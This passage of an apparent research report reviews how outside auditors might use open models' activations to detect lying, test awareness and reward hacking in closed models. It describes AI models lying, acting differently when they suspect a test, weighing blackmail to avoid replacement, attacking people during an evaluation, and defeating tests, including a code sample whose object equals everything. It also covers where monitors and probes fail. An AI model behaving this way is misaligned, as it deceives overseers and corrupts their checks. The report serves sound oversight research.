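The judge supplied AgentDecept's labels, so the probe could at best have agreed with the judge. Other studies compare probes and judges more fairly, but they all probe the model's own activations.

Large models are often good lie detectors without any special training. Hopkins and colleagues found that Qwen3-235B reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 with simple prompts, and that larger prompted models often beat the team's fine-tuned detectors. Models also did better when asked whether another AI had lied than when asked about themselves. This favours an outside auditor, who always has to use a second model. According to Al Zami and colleagues, a text-reading judge was also the strongest detector overall on Liars' Bench, although it couldn't detect false denials of knowledge, since those depend on what the model being judged knows.

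Cooney and colleagues compared a judge with probes on 31 open models that they had prompted to lie about trivia. The judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, read the reply and any written reasoning, but not the system prompt that told the model to lie or be honest. These are some of the results, as balanced accuracy:

| Model that lied | Probe of Goldowsky-Dill's type | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
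| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.77 | 0.52 |

The last three models don't write out their reasoning before they answer, and the judge's performance on them was close to chance. The judge counted a reply as a lie only if it was nearly certain, and a wrong trivia answer on its own could be an honest mistake. An outsider auditing a current closed model faces a similar problem, because the provider hides the raw reasoning.

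The probe still worked on these three models, but that doesn't show that outsiders should use a probe instead of a judge. The probe read activations from a model that had processed the instruction to lie, while the judge never saw that instruction. An auditor could give a proxy the instruction only if they had it, and they could then show it to the judge as well.

Hollinsworth and colleagues' comparison of probes with text monitors raises the same issue. Their best probes had an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on BashArena, another test of agents, against 0.977 and 0.976 for the best text monitors. The gap was wider at a strict threshold of 1% false positives, where one probe on Qwen3.5-397B caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the suspicious steps than a monitor using Kimi K3. The monitors were given the agent's actions but not its reasoning or system prompt, while the agent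 had processed the instructions for its secret task. Some of the probes' lead may come from traces of those instructions, which a replay of the visible transcript wouldn't contain.

Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim (2025), in *Benchmarking deception probes via black-to-white performance boosts*, compared text monitors alone with text monitors combined with probes. If J is the judge's score and P the probe's, the quantity of interest is

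boost = performance(J and P) − performance(J).

A probe's own AUROC doesn't determine whether it provides a boost, because even a probe weaker than the judge can help if it catches lies that the judge misses. Natarajan and colleagues report that Parrack and colleagues confirmed serious limitations of these probes, which often flag harmless fiction or role-play as deceptive. Hollinsworth and colleagues count the Parrack study among those in which probes do at least as well as text monitors, but describe the overall evidence from direct comparisons as mixed.

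For replay, P would come from the proxy, and both monitors would have to receive the same parts of the transcript. AgentDecept has the material for this test, but the labels would need to come from a source other than the judge being compared, such as human reviewers with the full execution record.

Saving compute is a weaker reason to use probes in replay than when a developer monitors its own model. The developer already has the activations, and a linear probe adds little more than a dot product. An outsider has to run the proxy over the whole transcript to get activations, which takes about as much compute as having the same model read the transcript and answer "yes" or "no". Replay saves compute only when compared with a judge that is larger than the proxy or writes out its reasoning first.

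## Inferring whether a closed model knows it is being tested

An auditor who suspects that a closed model behaves well only during tests could run the test prompts through an open model and apply a probe for evaluation awareness. This is a parallel run in which the open model need not answer. It has one advantage over replaying a suspected lie, because the auditor wrote the prompt and can give the proxy the same clues as the target. What the auditor can conclude depends on the question:

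| Question | What would answer it | What the proxy's activations contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Does the prompt look like a test? | A comparison with real requests | One more reader's reaction |
| Does the proxy represent it as a test? | A probe on the proxy, with suitable controls | The answer |
| Does the target recognise the test, and does it act differently as a result? | The target's internals, and its behaviour with and without the clues | An answer only on the assumption that both models react alike |

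Two versions of Claude show how much that assumption matters. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment in an environment that tempts models to cheat. Adding a line that told the model it was in a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. A proxy given this line would return the same score whichever model was the target. The experiment took a couple of days and used one environment, so peralice calls the result very tentative.

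Recognising a test is also different from acting on it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Nayan and colleagues that a model's ability to spot tests doesn't determine how much it acts on that recognition, or how well it can control this. It also cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they mention being tested.

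### A probe for tests in Llama

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, looked for evaluation awareness inside Llama 3.3 70B. They built their main probe from pairs of prompts with opposite answers. For example, one pair asks whether the model is aware that it is being evaluated, and ends with "(A)" for yes in one version and "(B)" for no in the other. They averaged the activations at the answer letter for each side of the pairs and used the difference between the two averages as the probe's direction. To score a new prompt, they took the dot product of each token's activation with this direction and averaged the results.

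The probe distinguished prompts labelled as testing from prompts labelled as real use with an AUROC of 0.816. Prompt length alone gave 0.584, the number of special characters 0.598, and a random direction 0.517. The researchers chose the best of 80 layers using the same labelled prompts, so 0.816 is probably a little too high.

They also checked whether the probe's direction affects behaviour. When they instructed Llama to do badly on questions about hazardous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 58.6% to 15.6%. Pushing its activations along the direction recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, while adding a line to the prompt that suggested real deployment recovered 83% of it. So even within one model, a direction that separates tests from real use may have little effect on the model's behaviour.

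### Whether awareness grows with size

The strongest closed models may be much larger than any proxy an outsider can run. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, offered a way to bridge the gap. They applied the same kind of probe to what they describe as 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, and reported a power law:

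d = a·Nᵇ,

where N is the number of parameters, d is the distance of the best layer's AUROC from 0.5, and a and b are fitted constants. Under such a law, every tenfold increase in size multiplies d by the same factor.

A power law of this kind can't continue indefinitely, because d can't exceed 0.5. Suppose d were 0.2 at 7 billion parameters and 0.3 at 70 billion. The law would predict 0.45 at 700 billion and 0.675 at 7 trillion, and the last value would mean an impossible AUROC of 1.175.

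The fit is also based on little data. The paper names ten models from the four families in its main analysis. Five are versions of Gemma 3, and no other family contributes more than two. The researchers left out Qwen, whose results did not follow the trend, because they suspected its training data included test material.

*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) repeated the experiment with more model sizes per family, using the same training pairs and test set. Manek also asked each model directly whether each prompt came from an evaluation or from deployment.

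| Model | Best AUROC | Position of best layer (1 is the last) | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.330 | 0.560 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.960 | 0.492 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.792 | 0.970 | 0.475 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.690 | 0.560 | 0.590 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.754 | 0.021 | 0.615 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.730 | 0.031 | 0.588 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.885 | 0.770 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.976 | 0.610 |
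| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.304 | 0.507 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 0.375 | 0.508 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 0.430 | 0.515 |

AUROC falls with model size in Gemma and goes up and down in Qwen. Across all eleven models, its rank correlation with size is −0.52. Manek also checked whether the models had memorised the test set and found no sign of it in Qwen or the other families. The conflict with the power law may come partly from the scoring. Chaudhary and colleagues treat an AUROC of 0.2 as equivalent to 0.8, since reversing the scores turns one into the other, whereas Manek records only the highest AUROC.

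The probe results don't predict the models' answers either. The rank correlation between probe AUROC and accuracy when asked is −0.26. The 1-billion-parameter Llama had the best probe score but answered at chance, and 40% of its answers were unusable.

The best layer moves from late to early as Qwen and Gemma grow. Manek cautiously suggests that larger models may represent the testing context more abstractly and make it available sooner. Qwen 2.5 14B's result has a simpler explanation. The model has 48 layers, so a position of 0.021 is the first layer. Manek reads the residual stream as it enters each layer, and at the first layer it contains only each token's starting vector, before attention has brought in any context. The average of those vectors depends on which tokens a prompt contains and how often, but not on their order. The probe's direction is just as uninformative there, because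 the starting vector at the answer position encodes only the answer token, such as "A" or "B". An AUROC of 0.754 at this layer therefore shows that the two sets of prompts use different words, and can't show that Qwen recognises a test.

These trends don't justify extrapolating to a larger closed model, because they differ in direction and an outsider usually doesn't know the closed model's size. There is better support for the more modest claim that open models often separate the two kinds of prompt. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer in all six models it tested, although four of Manek's eleven models fell below that.

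### Tests and things that look like tests

Benchmark questions usually have a fixed layout, such as four lettered options, while real users write more freely. A probe trained to separate the two might learn only the layout. Nguyen and colleagues compared their probe with prompt length and special characters, and Manek checked for memorisation, but neither control separates layout from purpose. Chaudhary and colleagues found that changing GPT-OSS 20B's chat template substantially lowered its peak score.

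Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, independently varied the layout and purpose of prompts to Llama 3.1 8B. Devbunova trained a standard probe on benchmark questions and real user prompts of similar length, and a second, "paired" probe on the same data plus conversational text from a test dataset and user prompts rewritten as benchmark questions. The table shows how often each probe labelled a prompt as an evaluation.

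| Prompts | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational text from a test dataset | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary user prompts | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User prompts rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe had learned the benchmark layout. Rewriting user prompts in an academic tone, without that layout, had almost no effect on the probe. Devbunova concludes that a probe can learn a prompt's purpose if the training data separates purpose from layout.

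The paired probe's success is weaker evidence for that than it appears. Its conversational "test" prompts were the opening lines of dialogues from the MuTual dataset, and an opening line may contain no sign of a test. A probe that labels all of them correctly may have learned to recognise the dataset. A better check would use test and deployment prompts from sources not used to train the probe.

### What developers find inside their own models

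Developers can look for evaluation awareness in the target itself by putting its activations into words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe one way to do this, developed at Anthropic, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They start with two copies of the target model. One copy receives an activation h and writes a short description of it. The other reconstructs the activation as ĥ from the description alone. Training reduces the squared error |h − ĥ|², which is larger when a description leaves out something important. The trained pairs recover 60% to 80% of the variation in activations. Training doesn't require each statement in a description to be true, and the descriptions often contain invented details, so the researchers put more trust in themes that recur across several tokens.

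In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 had the chance to blackmail an engineer in a simulated office to avoid being replaced. The model declined, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but the descriptions of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To measure this on a larger scale, the researchers sampled 50 tokens from each of the model's responses and counted a transcript as showing awareness if the description of any sampled token referred to a test. More than 5% of transcripts met this standard on 10 of 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, none of the model's responses expressed any awareness of being tested.

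These rates depend heavily on the 50-token rule. If one description in a thousand wrongly mentioned a test, and such errors were independent, about 5% (1 − 0.999⁵⁰) of transcripts in which the model was unaware of a test would count as aware. The method flagged 2 of 50 real coding sessions at Anthropic, and both were about designing evaluations. It can also miss awareness, since in the blackmail test the model openly mentioned being tested in more transcripts than the method flagged. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the rates only to compare conditions.

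cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a newer model for which Anthropic used a different measure. In 43% of audit transcripts, a judge found that internal readouts linked the model's awareness of being tested to a choice it made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much.

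The highest figure comes from a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). In 96% of runs, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's December findings. A model that considers this possibility may not believe it, and an auditor should be careful even when a model states a conclusion. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) studied an incident in which Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations. In replications, the model often reasoned on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people.

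Access to internals also allows a more direct test of whether a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. Hua and colleagues (whose work is also described in *A Calibrated Instrument*) trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its activations so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. An outsider can't do this to a closed model, and doing it to a proxy would show only how the proxy behaves. Similarly, the natural language autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released for popular open models describe only those models' activations.

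### Why matching a published rate proves little

Suppose a developer reports that its model recognised 20 of 100 test prompts as tests, and a probe on an open model also flags 20 of them. The two sets of 20 could overlap completely or not at all:

| Relationship | Flagged by both | Proxy only | Target only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same prompts | 20 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| No relationship | 4 | 16 | 16 | 64 |
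| Opposite prompts | 0 | 20 | 20 | 60 |

The published rate is 20% in every row. An auditor can also move the probe's threshold to make the proxy's rate equal any published figure, so matching rates are no evidence that the proxy works.

To validate the proxy, the auditor would need the target's result for each prompt, so that they could calculate how reliably the proxy scores the prompts the target recognised as tests above those it didn't. They should do this within each evaluation as well as across all of them. Otherwise, a proxy that only distinguished chemistry questions from blackmail scenarios could appear to track awareness because the target recognises one type more often. The comparison would test surrogate fidelity for awareness, but its labels would still be the developer's readouts, which have their own errors. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation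 awareness may be more common than the company believes.

An outsider can get case-by-case data from the target by asking it afterwards whether the transcript came from an evaluation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues caution that the question lets the model combine clues it had not put together while working, and that the model may not answer honestly. These labels could show whether the proxy predicts the target's answers, but not whether it predicts what the target had recognised earlier.

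### Screening prompts before the test

A proxy can still help an auditor write better tests, because the auditor can use it to find suspicious features in a prompt without drawing a conclusion about the target. Auditors need better tests, as a case in *A Calibrated Instrument* shows: an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

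In the invented company mailbox, every sender's address ended in "example.com". The auditor could run several drafts of this mailbox through an open model, along with real mailboxes they have permission to use, and revise the drafts that score as more test-like than the real ones. They could then give the closed model both the original and the revised version. If it leaks the confidential file only in the revised version, that difference is direct evidence about the closed model, regardless of what the open model's score meant. The auditor would still need to repeat the runs and check that the revision had not changed the task.

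Nguyen and colleagues used their probe in a similar way on four datasets for testing deception. It classified 100% of the insider-trading prompts as test-like, 94.2% of those on deliberate underperformance, 80.6% of the role-plays and 37.0% of a set of short, more realistic situations. But the choice of probe matters, since neither of Devbunova's probes labelled any of 920 prompts from two well-known safety benchmarks as evaluations.

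Some evidence also suggests that revising prompts can help. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic. One chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted to identify it. Opus 4.6's measured awareness of being tested was equal or lower on all eleven, although several differences were within the noise. Claude rewrote the prompts without a proxy's scores, so the result supports using realistic prompts but doesn't show that a proxy can choose the best ones.

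A simpler alternative to a proxy is to ask a person or a strong language model whether a prompt looks like a test. Devbunova cites a study by Needham and colleagues in which leading models separated evaluation transcripts from real ones with an AUROC of about 0.83, and people with about 0.92. Nguyen and colleagues prefer probes partly because asking a model about tests can itself suggest that it is being tested. That is a problem when questioning the target model, but not when screening a draft prompt, because a different model can read it. Unlike a probe, which returns only a score, a person or model judge can also identify the clue that gave the test away.

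Revising a prompt until its score falls may not make it less recognizable as a test. If the probe detects layout, removing the lettered options from a benchmark question might lower the score but leave the clue that the closed model picks up on. Averaging over tokens can also hide a few suspicious tokens in a long mailbox. A high score is therefore a reason to look at the draft again, but a low score doesn't show that the closed model will fail to recognize the prompt as a test.

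## Detecting reward hacking

An auditor can often find out whether a closed model cheated on an evaluation, though rarely whether it suspected it was being evaluated. The auditor can keep some of a programming task's tests hidden from the model, and can check a file-access log to see whether an agent opened an answer key. Unlike the labels in AgentDecept, labels from these sources don't depend on a judge's opinion. The auditor can compare a proxy's alarms with what the closed model did, so reward hacking is a good property for testing the proxy.

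### What tests and logs can settle

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) used such checks on three closed coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI. The agents worked on 154 hard programming problems. Each problem came in a folder with a test script and most of the test cases, all of which the agents could read and edit. The researchers held back up to ten cases per problem and recorded any change to the test files. They treated a program as suspect if it passed the visible cases but failed a hidden one.

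These checks are also sometimes wrong. Some honest programs failed a hidden case because they were too slow or missed an edge case. Three of Claude Code's programs passed every test with a rule of thumb that happened to suit the test data. Gemini deleted the test script six times, but it was probably tidying up, since its program was correct each time. Claude also hardcoded a few answers in some programs that still failed the visible tests, so an auditor who checks only passing programs would miss them.

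Researchers who build the loophole themselves can have more exact labels. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained models against a monitor that used the true labels. They also made weaker versions by randomly flipping labels until 90%, 70% or 50% were correct. These monitors gave them a scale for evaluating activation probes and text-reading judges.

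Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, give a clear example of a hack. The problem is to write an integer as a sum of six numbers that contain only the digits 0, 4 and 7. The model works on the mathematics for a while, then decides to defeat the check instead. Its program amounts to this:

```python
class Anything:
    def __eq__(self, other):
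        return True

def solution(n):
    return Anything()
```

The test runner checks whether the result equals the expected answer, and this object counts as equal to everything. Hidden tests that use the same comparison would pass too. To catch the trick, the auditor needs a different check, such as adding up the six numbers.

| Question | Visible in the transcript? |
|---|---|
| Does the program solve the problem? | Yes. The code ignores its input. |
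| Had the developer forbidden the trick? | Yes, if the auditor has the full prompt. Here the prompt describes the trick and forbids it. |
| Did the model understand that the trick defeats the test? | Only if it says so. The code makes it very likely. |
| Could the model have solved the problem honestly? | No. More attempts by the same model would give some evidence. |
| Did it want the reward, or had it given up on a real solution? | No. Its hidden reasoning might help. |

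The first two answers are enough to call this a reward hack, so a proxy could detect it without revealing anything about the model's motive. Motive matters more for a program that always returns −1, which could be a placeholder or a bet that most tests expect −1.

### Detectors that read the model's own activations

In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Falcon3 7B with adapters, which are small sets of added weights. For each model, they trained one adapter on ordinary instructions and another on examples of reward hacking. They then trained sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express an activation as a few active features, and fitted linear classifiers to tell the two adapters apart. The detector's score is the average of the classifiers' scores over tokens and layers.

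The detector's F1 ranged from 0.760 to 0.946 on further adapters whose training data contained 5% to 90% reward-hacking examples, using GPT-4o's judgments of the answers as the reference. Those figures are hard to interpret without knowing what share of the answers GPT-4o judged to be hacks. If 80% were, a detector that flagged every answer would have an F1 of 0.89. The classifiers also learned which adapter was running, so they may partly detect other effects of the fine-tuning.

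When the models reasoned step by step, Llama's score started high and declined, while Qwen's rose towards the end. An auditor who chose which token positions to check by studying one model family could therefore check the wrong ones in another.

In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) labelled individual runs instead. They collected 173,561 runs in which Qwen3-8B had up to three turns to solve a programming problem. The model could edit the tests in some runs and only read them in others. The prompts encouraged shortcuts. A GPT-5.4 judge labelled most of the runs, using the final files, a comparison of the tests before and after each run, and the results of visible and hidden tests. A human check of 305 runs, assisted by a language model, confirmed 97% of the labels.

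Hidden tests alone would have given worse labels. For example, an agent may try to cheat by deleting one failing test, but the exploit doesn't work if another test still fails. An activation detector trained only on successful exploits detected them with an AUROC of 0.987 on runs with editable tests. For all attempts, its AUROC was 0.303, so it usually scored attempts below honest runs.

The table shows results for detecting attempts. Jiang and colleagues calculated AUROC separately for each problem and averaged over 239 problems, so a detector could not raise its score by recognising problems where cheating was common.

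| Detector | All problems | Editable tests | Read-only tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations while Qwen writes | 0.987 | 0.981 | 0.997 |
| Activations while Qwen rereads the finished files | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| 22 simple features of the files | 0.985 | 0.991 | 0.973 |
| Writing activations and file features combined | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.999 |
| Qwen asked for a verdict | 0.785 | 0.672 | 0.995 |

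The second row is closest to replay. Activations recorded while the model reread the files worked slightly better than those recorded while it wrote them, which suggests that the files contain nearly all the evidence. The file features support this, though the judge also had some of them, which could raise their score. Activations helped most when the tests were read-only. The rereading result is encouraging for replay, but it doesn't show that a different model would do as well, because the same model wrote and reread the files.

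The detectors also worked on a more natural prompt that didn't encourage cheating. With this prompt and read-only tests, Qwen took shortcuts in only 37 of 4,000 runs. At a threshold that flagged 1% of honest runs in the main test, the detector in the first row caught 73% of these shortcuts (about 27) and flagged about 0.1% of the honest runs (about 4).

New kinds of cheating were harder to detect. Detectors trained without examples of test tampering had an AUROC of only 0.76 to 0.82 on it. In a different coding environment, the AUROC of the detector in the first row fell to 0.634, while a detector that combined the same activations in another way reached 0.917.

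### A detector built before the model learned to cheat

Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained a detector on GPT-OSS-20B and applied it to a later version of the model, which the UK AI Security Institute had trained by reinforcement learning in a coding environment with three loopholes. GPT-OSS-20B cheated in 5 of 1,995 responses, while fixed rules flagged 970 of the later version's responses.

To train the detector, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 write about 1,000 sequences of reasoning and code. About half used a loophole, and the rest either rejected one or never mentioned any. The researchers ran this text through the original GPT-OSS-20B and recorded its activations. The detector, a small transformer, condenses the activations up to each token into 128 numbers and learns to predict the next set. The first of the 128 numbers gives the cheating score.

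They then applied the detector, unchanged, to the later version's activations on 553 of that version's own responses. AUROC was 0.995 for tokens and 0.997 for whole responses. At the chosen threshold, the detector flagged all 278 responses labelled as cheating and 14 of the 275 others (5.1%). The researchers had looked at the later version's responses before choosing the threshold, so these error rates may be too low. The labels for whole responses came from rules that search the final answer for exploit code, without a judge. Ten of the 14 false alarms contained passages that a separate judge had marked as related to cheating.

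Lie detectors trained on other models' text did much worse in the Llama tests. Cheating may be easier to detect here because the prompt describes all three loopholes and the model often names its choice in its reasoning. In one response, it wrote "Instead use hack" before choosing the object that equals everything. The detector's score used that reasoning, which customers of a closed model wouldn't see.

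In an experiment closer to replay, the researchers trained GPT-OSS-20B again, this time reducing the reward for responses the detector flagged, which kept cheating near zero. When they ran the same 553 responses through these new versions, the detector still flagged nearly all the cheating responses and raised few false alarms. A model that rarely cheats can therefore represent cheating in text that a closely related model wrote.

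The threshold failed under a different training method, which lowered the detector's score directly through the model's activations. The detector raised no alarms on those 553 responses, although its token-level AUROC was still at least 0.992. An auditor who changes the proxy should therefore recalibrate the threshold, even if the AUROC remains high.

### Using one model's activations to train another

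In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) compared a model's own activations with those of a second model that didn't change during training. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on a game in which it combines numbers to reach a target. A file contains the target, but the prompt forbids opening it. The model can also succeed honestly by learning that the target is always the lowest number in a range given in the prompt. File access logs show in which runs the model cheated.

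For each problem, the model made 32 attempts, and the researchers adjusted the reward r of each attempt:

r′ = r − λ(M − M̄)/s.

M is the highest score of any token in an attempt along a direction for cheating, and M̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of M over the 32 attempts. The weight λ is at most 0.4, so an attempt whose M is two standard deviations above the mean loses up to 0.8.

The "frozen base" model in this experiment was Qwen3.6-35B, which is larger than the model being trained and isn't the model it was derived from. The researchers replayed the smaller model's attempts through Qwen3.6-35B.

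Without the adjustment, the share of attempts that opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. With scores from either model's activations, cheating nearly disappeared and honest solutions reached 96% to 98%. The researchers then tested the trained models on chess puzzles with a forbidden solution file. The models trained with their own activations solved 48% to 60% honestly, and those trained with the larger model's activations solved 71%. No group opened the file in more than 0.4% of puzzles.

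The larger model's activations therefore gave a useful training signal about text the model hadn't written. But the experiment measured behaviour after training, so it doesn't give a false-positive rate for the replay detector. The score also only had to rank attempts at the same problem, which is easier than deciding whether a single transcript should trigger an alarm.

In a second experiment, on harmful answers, Fel and colleagues compared a model with its true ancestor as the source of training scores. They trained Mistral 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B using scores from the activations of either the model in training or a frozen copy of its starting point. In a test that began each answer with words of compliance, Mistral's harmfulness score fell from 0.81 to 0.05 with its own activations and to 0.04 with the frozen copy's. Llama's fell from 0.71 to 0.02 with either. The frozen ancestor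 worked about as well as the model itself, though the small differences mean little with one run per setting.

After longer training with the frozen copy supplying the scores, Mistral's harmfulness stayed low, but its answers to harmful prompts became long moral lectures and it answered only 40% of safe prompts. A model can change the frozen copy's activations only by changing its own text, but it can learn to write text that scores well without being useful. A developer who trained a closed model against an open proxy could encounter the same problem.

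### How far these studies are from a closed model

| Experiment | Model that wrote the text | Model whose activations the detector read |
|---|---|---|
| Wilhelm and colleagues | Fine-tuned Qwen, Llama and Falcon | The same model |
| Jiang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | The same model |
| Ustaomeroglu and Qu, main test | GPT-OSS-20B after further training | The same model, with a detector trained on its ancestor |
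| Ustaomeroglu and Qu, later replay | GPT-OSS-20B after further training | Other versions trained from the same ancestor |
| Fel and colleagues, cheating | Qwen3.5-9B during training | Qwen3.6-35B |
| Fel and colleagues, harmful answers | Mistral and Llama during training | The same model or its frozen ancestor |

Most of these experiments show that activations contain a signal of reward hacking, but not that an unrelated proxy can detect reward hacking in a closed model's transcript. The experiment with two Qwen models comes closest, but both belong to the same developer's model family. A brief literature search found no study that used an open proxy's activations to detect reward hacking by a closed model.

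The transcripts from *EvilGenie* could be used for such a test, but Gabor and colleagues evaluated judges on 308 submissions, of which only 12 were positive cases. Even if a proxy caught all 12, its true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 78%. The proxy would also have little room to improve on a judge, because GPT-5 as a judge missed no known case and raised one false alarm on problems with clear rules.

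Judges have more trouble with long agent tasks. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models as judges on 5,021 examples from existing datasets, and the best had an AUROC of 0.962. But on two datasets of agents using tools over several turns, the share of hacks caught by the four strongest judges with complete results was 25 to 28 percentage points lower than on the other data. The datasets differ in many ways, so length and tool use may not be the cause. Agent tasks like these would still be good for testing whether a proxy's activations can be used to catch hacks that a judge misses, provided that tests or file logs supply the labels.

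## What proxy evidence can support in an audit

Outside audits of AI companies are about to become more common. On 29 September 2026, the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord calls for an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether each company's safety controls work, but creates no new regulatory requirements. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December. The pledge is still voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

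Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord also doesn't define who may audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments. These accounts describe no right for auditors to see a model's activations. An auditor without that access has to decide which conclusions a proxy can support.

### Five claims, from easiest to hardest

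| Claim | Evidence it needs | Replay | Parallel run | Transferred probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This transcript deserves review | Flagged transcripts contain problems more often than others | Yes | No, but it can suggest which tasks to check | Yes |
| This test looks artificial | A comparison with real requests | Not needed, since the prompt is enough | Yes, by running the prompts through the proxy | Can support the stronger claim that the target represents it as a test |
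| The target misreported | A log or other record that contradicts the report | Finds candidates | No | Finds candidates |
| The target knew | Evidence of the target's belief, and a detector that separates lies from sincere mistakes | Only if the transcript contains that evidence | Only suggests a hypothesis | Yes, if it works on the target's own lies and mistakes |
| The target has no hidden aim | A method that would have found any such aim | No | No | No, though it can count against particular aims |

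The claim that a transcript deserves review needs the least evidence because someone will then read the transcript. Suppose an auditor has 10,000 transcripts from a closed agent, of which 200 contain a false report, and has time to read about 300. A random selection would include about six of the false reports. At its strictest setting, the AgentDecept probe for falsification caught 18.9% of deceptive runs and, by the calculation given earlier, flagged at most 2.6% of other runs. At those rates, it would flag about 38 transcripts with false reports and at most about 255 without, so the auditor would find over six times as many false reports with the same amount of reading. If the error rates were worse on this agent, the auditor would discover it while reading.

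The claim that a test looks artificial is about the prompt, so the proxy only has to distinguish artificial prompts from realistic ones reasonably well. If the closed model behaved well on a test that looks artificial, the auditor can say this is weak evidence of how it behaves in real use, without claiming that the model detected the test.

The auditor should rely on the log to show that the target misreported. Once the log has established whether it did, the proxy's alarm is irrelevant. Without a log, the auditor has only the alarm, and in the example only 38 of 293 alarms are correct, which is too few to justify accusing a model of misreporting.

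The claim that the target knew its report was false depends on the target's internal state. FAR.AI's *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* argues that strategic deception probably requires a model to represent both the truth it is concealing and the fact that it is deceiving. According to the paper, probes have the advantage of using the target's own representations, so they don't require a monitor as capable as the target. Replay loses this advantage, because the proxy has to work from the text and may be less capable than the target.

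The hardest claim to support is that a model has no hidden aim, because a model can have an aim that has not yet affected anything it wrote. The same team cite an auditing exercise at Anthropic in which the group with only black-box access failed to find a model's hidden misbehaviour. In their own study of deliberate underperformance, the testers could not identify the underperforming models by black-box methods. Replay would have relied on the same outputs alone. A transferred probe could do more, because an auditor could ask the target about particular aims and have the provider apply a lie probe to its denials. But this covers only the aims the auditor thought to ask about, and it works only if the model internally represents the denial as false.

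### Why no alarm is weaker evidence than an alarm

The effect of a missing alarm can be calculated in the same way as the effect of an alarm. Its likelihood ratio is

(1 − true-positive rate) / (1 − false-positive rate).

For the AgentDecept probe at its strictest setting, this is 0.811/0.974, or 0.83, so a missing alarm barely changes the odds. FAR.AI's lie probe, which read the activations of the model that was lying, gives a very different result. The table starts from a 2% probability in both cases:

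| Detector | Caught | False alarms | Probability after an alarm | Probability after no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay probe for false reports | 18.9% | At most 2.6% | At least 13% | About 1.7% |
| Probe for lies on the model's own activations | 94% | 3% | 39% | 0.13% |

The two probes detect different things on different tasks, so the table doesn't measure how much replay loses. It does show that a strict threshold can make an alarm informative while making the absence of one almost uninformative. Lowering the threshold would help catch visible misreporting. At its loosest setting, the AgentDecept probe caught all 37 deceptive runs, but with more false alarms.

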